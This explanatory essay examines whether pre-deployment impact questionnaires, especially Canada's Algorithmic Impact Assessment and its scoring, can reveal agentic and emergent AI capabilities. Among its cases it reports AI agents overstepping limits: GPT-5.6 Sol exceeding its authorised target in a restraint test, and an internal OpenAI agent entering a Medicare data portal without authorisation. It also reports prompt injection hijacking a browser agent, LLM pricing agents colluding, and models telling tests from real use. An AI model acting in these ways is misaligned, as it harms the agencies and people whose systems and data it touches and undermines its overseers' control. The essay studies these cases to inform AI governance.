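# Can pre-deployment impact questionnaires detect agentic and emergent AI capabilities?

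## Impact questionnaires, capability tests and what detection means

An impact questionnaire is a set of questions about a planned automated system's purpose, data, effects on people and safeguards. The organisation that will build or use the system answers them, normally before deployment. Governments began to adopt these forms in the late 2010s, when public agencies were already using software to score defendants, evaluate teachers and match pupils to schools. Each of those programs did one job, which whoever commissioned it could describe. Many newer systems are built on models that can do many jobs, including some that nobody has tried. Whether a form can reveal the risks of such a system depends partly on what the form was designed to do and partly on what counts as revealing a risk.

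### Where the questionnaires came from

The format comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes an action that would significantly affect the environment. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst lists the fields that have copied the method: privacy, data protection, human rights, police technology and, in Canada, algorithmic decisions. He says the method is meant to make the people who build a system think methodically about its effects while the system is still easy to change, and to have them record their decisions and reasons for others to use later.

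NEPA requires agencies to follow a procedure but does not dictate the result. When the US Supreme Court ruled in 2025 on a planned railway in the Uinta Basin, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as E&E News reported in *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*. The Court also held that the agency did not have to study upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time and place, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*. So an agency can describe a serious harm accurately and go ahead anyway, and some harms fall outside the impact statement, two limits that also matter for algorithms.

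In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, proposed a version for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). Each agency would assess its own systems, tell the public about them before acquiring them, take comments and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment. It would renew the assessment on a schedule, for example every two years. Later discussion tends to forget that the proposal divided the work between agency staff and external researchers. The staff would evaluate potential effects on fairness, justice and bias. The researchers would get access to the running system, for example within six months of deployment, to "discover, measure, or track impacts".

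Reisman and colleagues also acknowledged that environmental assessments, the precedent for algorithmic ones, can fail. In Corpus Christi, Texas, residents of a historically Black neighbourhood won a multi-million-dollar settlement because an environmental assessment had not anticipated that a highway would segregate them further. Reisman and colleagues warned that, without oversight, agencies could complete an algorithmic assessment as a formality and then forget about it.

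Canada was working on its own version at the same time. A draft white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada* (2018), raised the possibility of sorting public programmes by risk, so that a minor service would not carry the same burden as a critical one, and promised a tool to score them. Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer who advised on the design, described the plan in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. An electronic survey would replace the usual long written report, help institutions evaluate their systems, recommend suitable oversight and give the public something to inspect and compare. Corriveau called scoring the team's greatest challenge. The team had tried two systems, thought neither optimal, and was still asking outsiders whether it had the right questions.

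The Canadian minister Jane Philpott launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 4 March 2019 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians*, 2019). The directive governs administrative decisions, meaning government decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments must complete its questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), when design begins and again before the system goes live. The 2019 version had around 60 questions and took at least 35 minutes, according to the OECD Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. The current version has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and the answers place a project at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment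 tool*). Departments must publish the final result and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

### General-purpose models, agents and emergent capabilities

The 2018 white paper covered only "narrow" AI and called general intelligence "still highly theoretical". Its example was a system trained to identify high-risk travellers, which could not simply switch to translation. That fairly described the software departments were buying then, but it no longer describes what they can buy, so the vocabulary has to change. Loose terms do damage here. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed highly cited research on AI in government and found that 41% of the papers drew more general conclusions than the system under study could support.

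A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between general-purpose and task-specific AI to how each is trained. Developers of a task-specific system start from examples of one task, such as past loan applications and their outcomes, and train the system to reproduce the right answers. A general-purpose language model learns by filling in missing words across huge amounts of text, and so forms an internal representation of language that it can apply to tasks it wasn't trained for. For example, the model behind a chatbot can draft a complaint to a landlord, translate it into French and then repair a spreadsheet formula.

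An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited human supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that there is no settled definition, though *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) finds that most definitions share autonomy, goal-directedness and long, complex tasks. Typical actions include creating files, doing things on the web and delegating work to other agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). For example, an assistant asked to move a dental appointment is acting as an agent if it reads the calendar, opens the clinic's website, picks a slot and confirms it, but not if it only suggests a good time to call.

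An emergent capability is an ability that nobody designed or predicted, and that becomes apparent only when people train the model further, test it or use it. For example, an office might install a model to summarise letters, and months later a clerk might find that it can also write working code to search the case database. The company that trained the model may already have known about this ability. In that case it is not emergent in the strict sense, but the official filling in the questionnaire still doesn't know about it.

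A capability evaluation is a test in which a model or agent attempts tasks, so that the testers can measure what it can do. They might give an agent fifty broken programs and count how many it repairs. The familiar equivalent is a driving test. An impact questionnaire is closer to the application form for the licence, with its boxes for eyesight and medical conditions. (Researchers also put questionnaires to the models themselves, describing a hypothetical situation and recording which answer the model picks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises that practice. In an impact questionnaire the respondents are people.)

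### Recording, routing and discovering

The licence comparison suggests that a form and a test serve different purposes. An instrument can record what the respondent already knows, route a project to further checks, or reveal something that nobody yet knows.

Recording is the simplest of these. A project lead knows whether the system will use personal information and writes it down. Selbst expects assessments to improve design only in organisations that already feel a social obligation. But he thinks the documentation can justify the regime whatever the organisation's motives, because policymakers and the public learn things from it that they could not learn otherwise.

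Routing means that an answer determines the project's next step. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that finds its planned processing to be high-risk must consult the regulator. In Canada, the impact level determines, among other things, what sort of peer review a system gets. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out a fuller process for agents. Assessors first ask what could go wrong and how badly. They turn the answers into requirements with measurable thresholds, which determine what gets tested. Testers then gather the evidence by running the agent repeatedly with the model, prompt and tools held fixed. The failure rates inform the decision to deploy the agent, block it, or give it more or less autonomy.

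Discovery produces a fact that nobody knew beforehand. Capability evaluations, monitoring after deployment and the outside research that AI Now wanted can all do this, though none is certain to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. But a questionnaire can only collect what its respondent can report. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* states that assessments made in advance rest on existing information, such as earlier uses, measurements from test environments and accounts of how developers built the system. A questionnaire can therefore include a test result only if somebody has already run the test.

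Only discovery is detection in the strict sense. A good question can start an inquiry, which is a reasonable objection to drawing the line so firmly. An official who reads "Could the system take actions outside its assigned task?" may realise that she has no idea, call the supplier and learn something alarming. This presumably does happen, and it is close to what Selbst means by making people think. But the discovery comes from the call. The form deserves credit for prompting it, but it can do so only if the official has someone to call and a reason to bother, and an official with a deadline can write "no" instead.

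### A chain of conditions

A form can still catch a risk without discovering it, if the respondent already knows about the risk and the answer leads to action. Five things have to go right:

- **Scope (S):** the rules require the form for this system.
- **Question (Q):** some question covers the risk.
- **Knowledge (K):** the respondent knows the answer.
- **Accuracy (A):** the respondent gives the answer accurately.
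- **Consequence (C):** the answer changes what happens next.

The probability that all five hold is a product of conditional probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier conditions have already held:

P(catch) = P(S) × P(Q | S) × P(K | S, Q) × P(A | S, Q, K) × P(C | S, Q, K, A)

An impact questionnaire can miss a capable system simply because the system's use is out of scope. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but excludes one that directs clients to government websites. It also excludes research and the drafting of documents where these do not affect anyone's rights or interests. These exclusions make sense for a rule about administrative decisions, but they also mean that a department could give its research staff a capable agent with access to files and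 the web, and probably never have to complete the AIA.

A questionnaire may lack the right question, as Corriveau feared, but with agents, better drafting alone would not solve the problem. Conventional risk management relies on assessors listing the full scope of an activity in advance, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this approach fails for agents with a broad remit. According to the same paper, the usual response is to restrict the agent's actions until they fit a traditional assessment. That works, but it removes much of what made the agent attractive.

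The older forms assumed, above all, that respondents understood the system they were assessing. Selbst thinks impact assessments are most useful when a project's creators have the expertise to estimate its effects but lack the incentive to do so. Wang and colleagues add that past rules on audits and assessments assumed developers could meaningfully evaluate a system before deployment. A department that licenses a general-purpose model did not create it and may know little about how it behaves. The AIA instructions make the problem worse by telling respondents who do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score.

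Respondents who do know may distort their answers. Selbst's reasons, fear of liability and the profit motive, concern private firms and apply less neatly to civil servants, but an official whose honest answer would add months of review also has a motive. A law can also require an accurate statement without requiring anyone to act on it, as NEPA does. Canada's directive is stronger on paper because it attaches duties to impact levels, but how much those duties achieve is an empirical question. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how people carry them out.

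The losses add up quickly. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 deployments each have one serious risk.

| Condition | Invented probability, given the conditions above it | Risks still on course to be caught | Final result if this condition always held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.8 | 800 | 5.4% |
| Question | 0.5 | 400 | 8.6% |
| Knowledge | 0.3 | 120 | 14.4% |
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 108 | 4.8% |
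| Consequence | 0.4 | 43 | 10.8% |

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.0432, or about 4%. The form therefore misses about 957 risks in 1,000, even though four of the five figures are at least 0.4 and the fifth is 0.3. The last column shows roughly where effort would help most. Perfect knowledge would more than triple the product, while perfect honesty would barely raise it, because respondents in this example are already honest nine times out of ten.

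The chain is an aid to reasoning, not a measured result, and someone with different guesses could get 40% or 0.4%. It also counts every risk equally and leaves out false alarms and any bad projects the form deters before anyone fills it in. Each probability has to be conditional because the conditions can depend on one another. For instance, a respondent who knows about a grave risk may have more reason to play it down than one who knows about a trivial risk, so an estimate of honesty based on routine questions would be too high for grave risks, where honesty matters most.

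Whatever the guesses, a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. If respondents know the answer three times in ten, then wider scope, better questions, complete honesty and strict enforcement can together raise the result to at most 30%. For an emergent capability that nobody has yet tested for or run into, the knowledge factor is zero, more or less by definition. The form can then help only if "we don't know" is an acceptable answer and giving it sends the system to someone who will find out.

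## What can be known about a general-purpose agent before deployment

A department that buys software to sort visa applications can learn a good deal about it before switching it on. The developer normally holds back some past applications with known outcomes. Comparing the software's answers on those cases with the real outcomes gives an error rate, and splitting the errors by nationality or age shows whether it treats some groups worse. With these figures, which the supplier probably has if the department doesn't, an official can fill in most of a questionnaire from evidence.

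Wang and colleagues attribute this to the system's single task, which determines what testers should measure. The task also limits what the system will receive (a visa sorter gets only visa applications), so a decent sample of cases can represent its inputs, and a second team with the same data should reproduce the first team's result. Wang and colleagues accept that such tests still go wrong in practice, but people can at least agree on what a good test would look like.

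A general-purpose model is trained to predict text, which is not itself a real-world task, so its training doesn't make clear what to test. Testers instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning or language comprehension, usually with multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "quite tenuous". A model that accepts any text or image, or an agent that reads web pages, can also receive almost any input.

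Knowledge of the system is also split between organisations. The developer of a single-task system often builds it with the customer, so both can foresee most of the ways it might do harm. The developer of a general-purpose model may never learn what a customer uses it for, and the customer can adapt the model without knowing how the developer made it. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that harm depends on users, implementation and the organisation around the model, and a developer testing the model alone sees none of these.

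They conclude that regulators should mostly target uses and consequences. That conclusion suits impact questionnaires better than it may seem to, since a form like Canada's covers one system in one administrative setting. Suppose a department licenses a general-purpose model, gives it no tools, feeds it one kind of document and asks it one question. The resulting system is more or less equivalent to the visa sorter, and the department can test it on old cases and report the result. How much the respondent can know is therefore a matter of degree, and the deployer partly controls it.

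But people buy agents for their breadth, and the number of possible set-ups grows quickly as options are added. A hypothetical platform that offers three models, ten optional tools and three levels of autonomy has 3 × 2¹⁰ × 3 = 9,216 possible set-ups, even before counting different prompts. Most of them presumably behave alike, but nobody knows in advance which ones don't.

### The dispute over emergence

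If developers could forecast a model's abilities, a respondent could at least use the forecast. Whether they can has been disputed since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In their examples, which included arithmetic with numbers of a few digits, performance stayed close to zero until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply.

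Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness often comes from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. Let p be the probability that it gets one token right, and suppose for simplicity that errors are independent. If the marker gives credit only when all k tokens are right, then

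P(whole answer right) = pᵏ

If a model has an independent probability p of getting each token right, and a ten-token answer counts only when every token is correct, its score is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 2.8% at p = 0.7 and 35% at p = 0.9. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, scores rose fairly smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which requires an exact match. Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that strict scoring hides gradual progress.

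The reply is persuasive about the curves, but it is of limited help to an official with a questionnaire. Real tasks are often marked all-or-nothing. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps in transferring a payment has not transferred it. The same formula applies with steps in place of tokens, so steady progress per step can still turn a useless agent into a working one rather suddenly. Gradual progress is also visible only if someone has chosen the ability and plotted it. For a questionnaire, what matters is whether the office is surprised, and a skill that improved smoothly for three years will still surprise an office that never measured it.

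Work since then suggests that overall trends in AI capability are easier to predict than performance on individual tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that the best models could finish half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This unusually regular trend is useful for planning, but it does not identify which tasks will become possible next. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to predict the task performance of large models from small ones. Performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

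A different approach starts from how often people will use the model. Say a model does something dangerous once in a million requests. Ten thousand test requests have about a 1% chance of showing it, while a service that handles a million requests a day has a 63% chance of producing it on the first day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a given behaviour, measured how the highest of those likelihoods grew with the number of requests, and extrapolated. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times more requests than they had tested. This method seems to be one of the more practical ones for anyone who has to sign a statement before deployment. However, somebody must name the behaviour first and have access to the model and its output probabilities, and few departments have that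 access.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues still argued that it can be exceedingly difficult to predict a model's performance from a limited set of tests, because prompts, further training and other adaptations change its behaviour so much. All of these adaptations can happen after the questionnaire has been completed.

### Getting more out of the same model

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, more computation or further training. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Changing either can change what a system does, even if the model stays the same. A set of puzzle games provides the clearest recent example.

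ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that frontier models scored under 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

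The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses older material when the conversation gets long, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers reasonably use the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms, so its lower score was never meant to show the most the model can do.

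ARC Prize published fuller results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
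| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising the effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points on the standard setup but almost nothing on the adapted setup, where the score is already near the top. A tester who varied only the effort would therefore have found a real effect but missed the larger one, which comes from changing the setup. The adapted setup also cost less at every level of effort, so an assessor could not count on expense to deter people from getting the most out of the model.

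OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own staff were also puzzled when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the games. Switching on two settings, one for keeping the reasoning and one for compressing it, tripled the score. With OpenAI's setup, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in publishing this, but if the company that trained the model could be surprised by how it behaved in somebody else's software, a department that rents it has little chance of predicting its behaviour any better.

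In March 2026, an official could fairly have concluded from the best evidence that an agent could not find its way around an unfamiliar system without instructions. By November, that conclusion was wrong. New models had raised the standard score from under 1% to 70.3%, and a change in how the software stores its reasoning had supplied the remaining 29.7 points. The official might well have noticed the new models, because they have new names and are announced, but could easily have missed the software change.

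This example has limits, since an agent that masters puzzle games could still mishandle a benefits file. The model probably had the ability all along and the standard setup failed to show it, but that doesn't help a respondent who has only the standard result. The gap is not unique to OpenAI. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter.

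### New tools, new models and other people's agents

A new tool can change an agent as much as a better memory can. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools and data, so someone may be able to add a capability in an afternoon without buying anything. For example, an assistant that drafts letters becomes a different sort of system when a colleague connects it to the mail server. Canada's rule about updating assessments helps only if someone recognises that connecting a tool changes what the system does.

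An agent's autonomy can also change unnoticed. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, requires human approval for actions by default, but the person setting up an agent can remove that requirement. Agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. Two Breeze customers could therefore truthfully give opposite answers to a question about human oversight.

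Sometimes the vendor makes the change. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better at demanding work while using fewer tokens. A public body might easily take longer than those few months to get one assessment approved.

An update can make a system both safer and more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The same announcement reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7%. A questionnaire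 completed for either model would therefore describe the other badly. OpenAI also changed the scaffold of its coding agent at the same time, to speed up computer use. It had designed the test of restraint after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so a department could not have obtained the 48% figure before the incident.

A deployer may not know which model it is using. Breeze selects one automatically from OpenAI's range, and nine of the agents in the Index let users switch between companies' models. Where the vendor allows it, a respondent can require a fixed model version in the contract, which would keep her answers accurate for longer. But she would then miss later improvements, including safety improvements like the one above.

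The last source of change is the hardest to put on a form because it comes from other people's agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language-model agents set prices in simulated markets. The agents charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. A seller who tested her own agent in isolation would have seen nothing wrong with it. The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 4,950 among a hundred.

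A deployer also cannot count on knowing when another agent is present. For 21 of the 30 products in the Index, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six of them present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Hostile content on a page can have much the same effect as a hostile agent. In 2025 security researchers showed that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, so its behavior depends in part on who wrote the pages it reads.

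### What vendors disclose

A respondent who doesn't know an answer can ask the supplier, and a sensible form would tell her to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives some idea of what she could find in public sources. It covers 30 products, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue high-level goals, act on a computer through tools and cope with unfamiliar tasks. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skills, and either it or its developer had to be sufficiently prominent.

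Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, using only public material such as documentation, demos and published papers, without testing the agents. Each researcher handled certain kinds of field across all the products, which helps consistency, and at least one colleague checked every entry. They resolved disagreements on 37 entries by discussion. The companies then had four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% responded, but only 4 of the 30 offered substantive comments.

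The researchers found no information for 17% of the Index's fields (227). The share was 56% for fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240).

| Safety disclosure, from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Third-party testing documented | 3 |
| Safety document written for the agent itself | 4 |
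| Results on capability tests published | 9 |

The figure of four comes from the main findings, although a case study in the same paper counts only two. Most safety documents describe the underlying model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. The Index warns that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators who rely on them.

The gaps are largest in the products a government office would be most likely to buy. Business platforms lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Vendors of business platforms tend to treat safety as data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for instance, reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but publishes neither the methods nor the results. The researchers describe an agent on such a platform as the joint product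 of the platform company and the customer. The company can't anticipate every use, the customer can't inspect the model, and neither fully sees what the other has contributed.

These are counts of what companies publish. "None found" in the Index means that the researchers found no public information, and a company may have run extensive tests and kept them private. A large public buyer could make disclosure a condition of the contract, and probably should. The figures are also almost a year old, and the market changes quickly. Still, they suggest that a respondent who relies on the vendor's website will often not find the information the form asks for, and in Canada would have to choose the lowest-scoring option.

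### The Medicare portal breach

Pre-deployment questionnaires assume that someone will answer them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Services Australia had not bought or deployed the agent and did not know it existed.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, then on 19 June found a way into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training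 and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said much the same when he made the breach public, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it handled its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

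Probably no questionnaire could have caught this. Services Australia had no system to assess. OpenAI did, but it says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation, before most impact questionnaires apply. The case is awkward partly because evaluation is also how developers find out what an agent can do. Even if OpenAI had filled in a form for that run, a conscientious employee could have answered in good faith that the purpose was research on medical spending, that no one planned to use personal data, and that no decision about any individual depended on the result. Those answers would have made the run look like one of the least risky uses of an agent.

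## How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into an impact level

Before anyone fills in Canada's AIA, someone has to decide that the project needs one. In its scope guide, the Government of Canada sets five tests, and a system must meet all of them:

- A federal department uses it. The rule covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, or the Canadian Armed Forces.
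- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It makes or supports an administrative decision.
- It replaces or assists human judgment. A program that only applies an age limit from a regulation does neither.
- It is in production, meaning that it affects real clients. A small pilot counts if its outputs contribute to decisions about some of them.

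These tests cover a broad range of technology, from simple if-then rules to generative AI, but only when it is involved in administrative decisions. A system that only shows an officer a summary during a decision already counts as partial automation. Agents are therefore not exempt from the AIA just because they are new or because a person makes the final decision. National security systems are outside the directive, though the guide encourages departments to apply as many of the requirements to them as they safely can.

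The production test fits agents less well than it fits older software. A system in a sandbox or research lab is out of scope as long as nobody uses its results in decisions about real clients. That makes sense for a model that scores old visa files, which can't hurt anyone until an officer acts on a score, but an agent with internet access can affect outsiders while its developers are still experimenting, as the Medicare breach showed. The AIA doesn't cover such experiments, though rules on privacy and security still do.

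A department also needs a new assessment if it later upgrades a system's analytical capabilities or functioning, applies it to a different group of clients, or uses it for another service. It doesn't need one for routine maintenance, security patches, a move to another host, or retraining that leaves the capabilities largely unchanged. These lists work for software the department controls. But when a vendor replaces the model underneath an agent, the change could belong on either list, and someone would have to test the new model to find out which.

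### When departments complete it

The second of the two assessments before launch is meant to confirm that the results describe the system the team built. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the revised questions, many of which change from "Will you" at the design stage to "Have you" at implementation.

After launch, the department must also review the AIA on a schedule, even if the system hasn't changed. This requirement is fairly new. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 directive required an update only after a change in functionality or scope. Departments choose their own review intervals, and the guidance suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle high volumes, affect many clients, operate in a fast-changing environment or are rated Level III or IV.

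An earlier online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* kept answers on the respondent's own computer, where the government could not access them. This protected unfinished work, but it also meant that a team could try different answers, see which impact level each set produced, and leave no trace of the drafts.

### The scoring

Each option in a scored question carries a fixed number of points. In its notes to the form's source code, the Government of Canada gives the example of a yes/no question where "Yes" adds three points and "No" adds none. The points don't depend on how sure the respondent is or what evidence she has, though she should be ready to produce documents on request.

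The raw impact score is the sum of the points from 65 risk questions, with a maximum of 169. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides the questions into six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all risk points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
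| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% (rounded) |

The current score, after any deduction for safeguards, determines the impact level. Expressed as a percentage of the maximum, 0 to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV. (The bands use whole percentages, so 43 points, or 25.4%, falls between two of them. Presumably rounding settles it.)

The system and algorithm areas, which deal most directly with the technology, are worth 32 points together, or 19% of the total. A project with full marks in both, all 8 points for the type of decision and nothing elsewhere would score 40 points, or 24%, which is still Level I. A project could also reach Level IV without scoring any points on system and algorithm, because the other four areas add up to 137 points, or 81%.

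No real project would score like that. The weighting is also defensible for government decisions, since a crude spreadsheet that cuts off disability payments can do far more damage than a sophisticated neural network that sorts parking permits. But it is harder to defend for an agent, because the harm an agent might do depends on what it is able to do. A respondent who doesn't know that an agent can send email won't think to rate the harm from a misdirected message.

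The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 75 points, of which 10 are for consultations and 65 for safeguards such as data checks, audit trails and privacy protection. These points work like a switch. Below 80% of the maximum, which is 60 points, they have no effect. From 60 points upwards, the project gets a 15% deduction:

current score = raw impact score, if the mitigation score is below 60

current score = 0.85 × raw impact score, if the mitigation score is 60 or more

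A project with a raw impact score of 95 has 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. It stays there with 59 mitigation points, but a 60th triggers a deduction that lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, and moves it to Level II. The deduction has the same effect on any raw score from 87 to 99. It can also move a project from Level IV to Level III, or from Level II to Level I, if the raw score is close enough to the boundary.

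This seems an odd way to encourage safeguards. A team with 45 mitigation points gains nothing from adding ten more, and a team with 60 has no further score-based reason to add any. A team with 59 has a strong reason to find one more. At the design stage, a plan can be enough to earn that point, since many of the questions then are about what the team will do. The second assessment should replace those plans with facts.

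### What each level requires

Duties depend on the impact level. The table shows the main ones as they stand in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments from November 2024. A deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and an assistant deputy minister is one rank below. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

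| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human role | System may decide; people check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation to clients | General explanation online | Also an individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
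| Analysis of effects on different population groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | General | General | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to publish the amended directive in late spring 2025, according to its wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The adopted text may differ from the proposal in places. The numbering changed, since the analysis of population groups was subsection 6.3.7 in the proposal and is 6.3.8 in the current guidance. The most important steps probably stayed the same, because the 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already had the same numbers of reviewers, the same requirement for a human to make the final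 decision from Level III up, and the same approvals at Levels III and IV.

Safeguards move the project with 95 points from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. A department can therefore get permission for a system to decide alone by consulting people and keeping good records. Lighter oversight of a well-documented system is fair if the documents cover the risk in question.

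Level I requires no outside review, but other duties apply at every level. Before a system goes into production, departments must have processes to test the data and the model for bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. Afterwards, they must monitor outcomes. They must also consult their lawyers and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

### When nobody knows the answer

Respondents will not know the answers to some questions, especially early in a project. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to "select the lowest score option for the question" in those cases. It gave the same instruction in May 2024, before the form was rewritten, when the AIA had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

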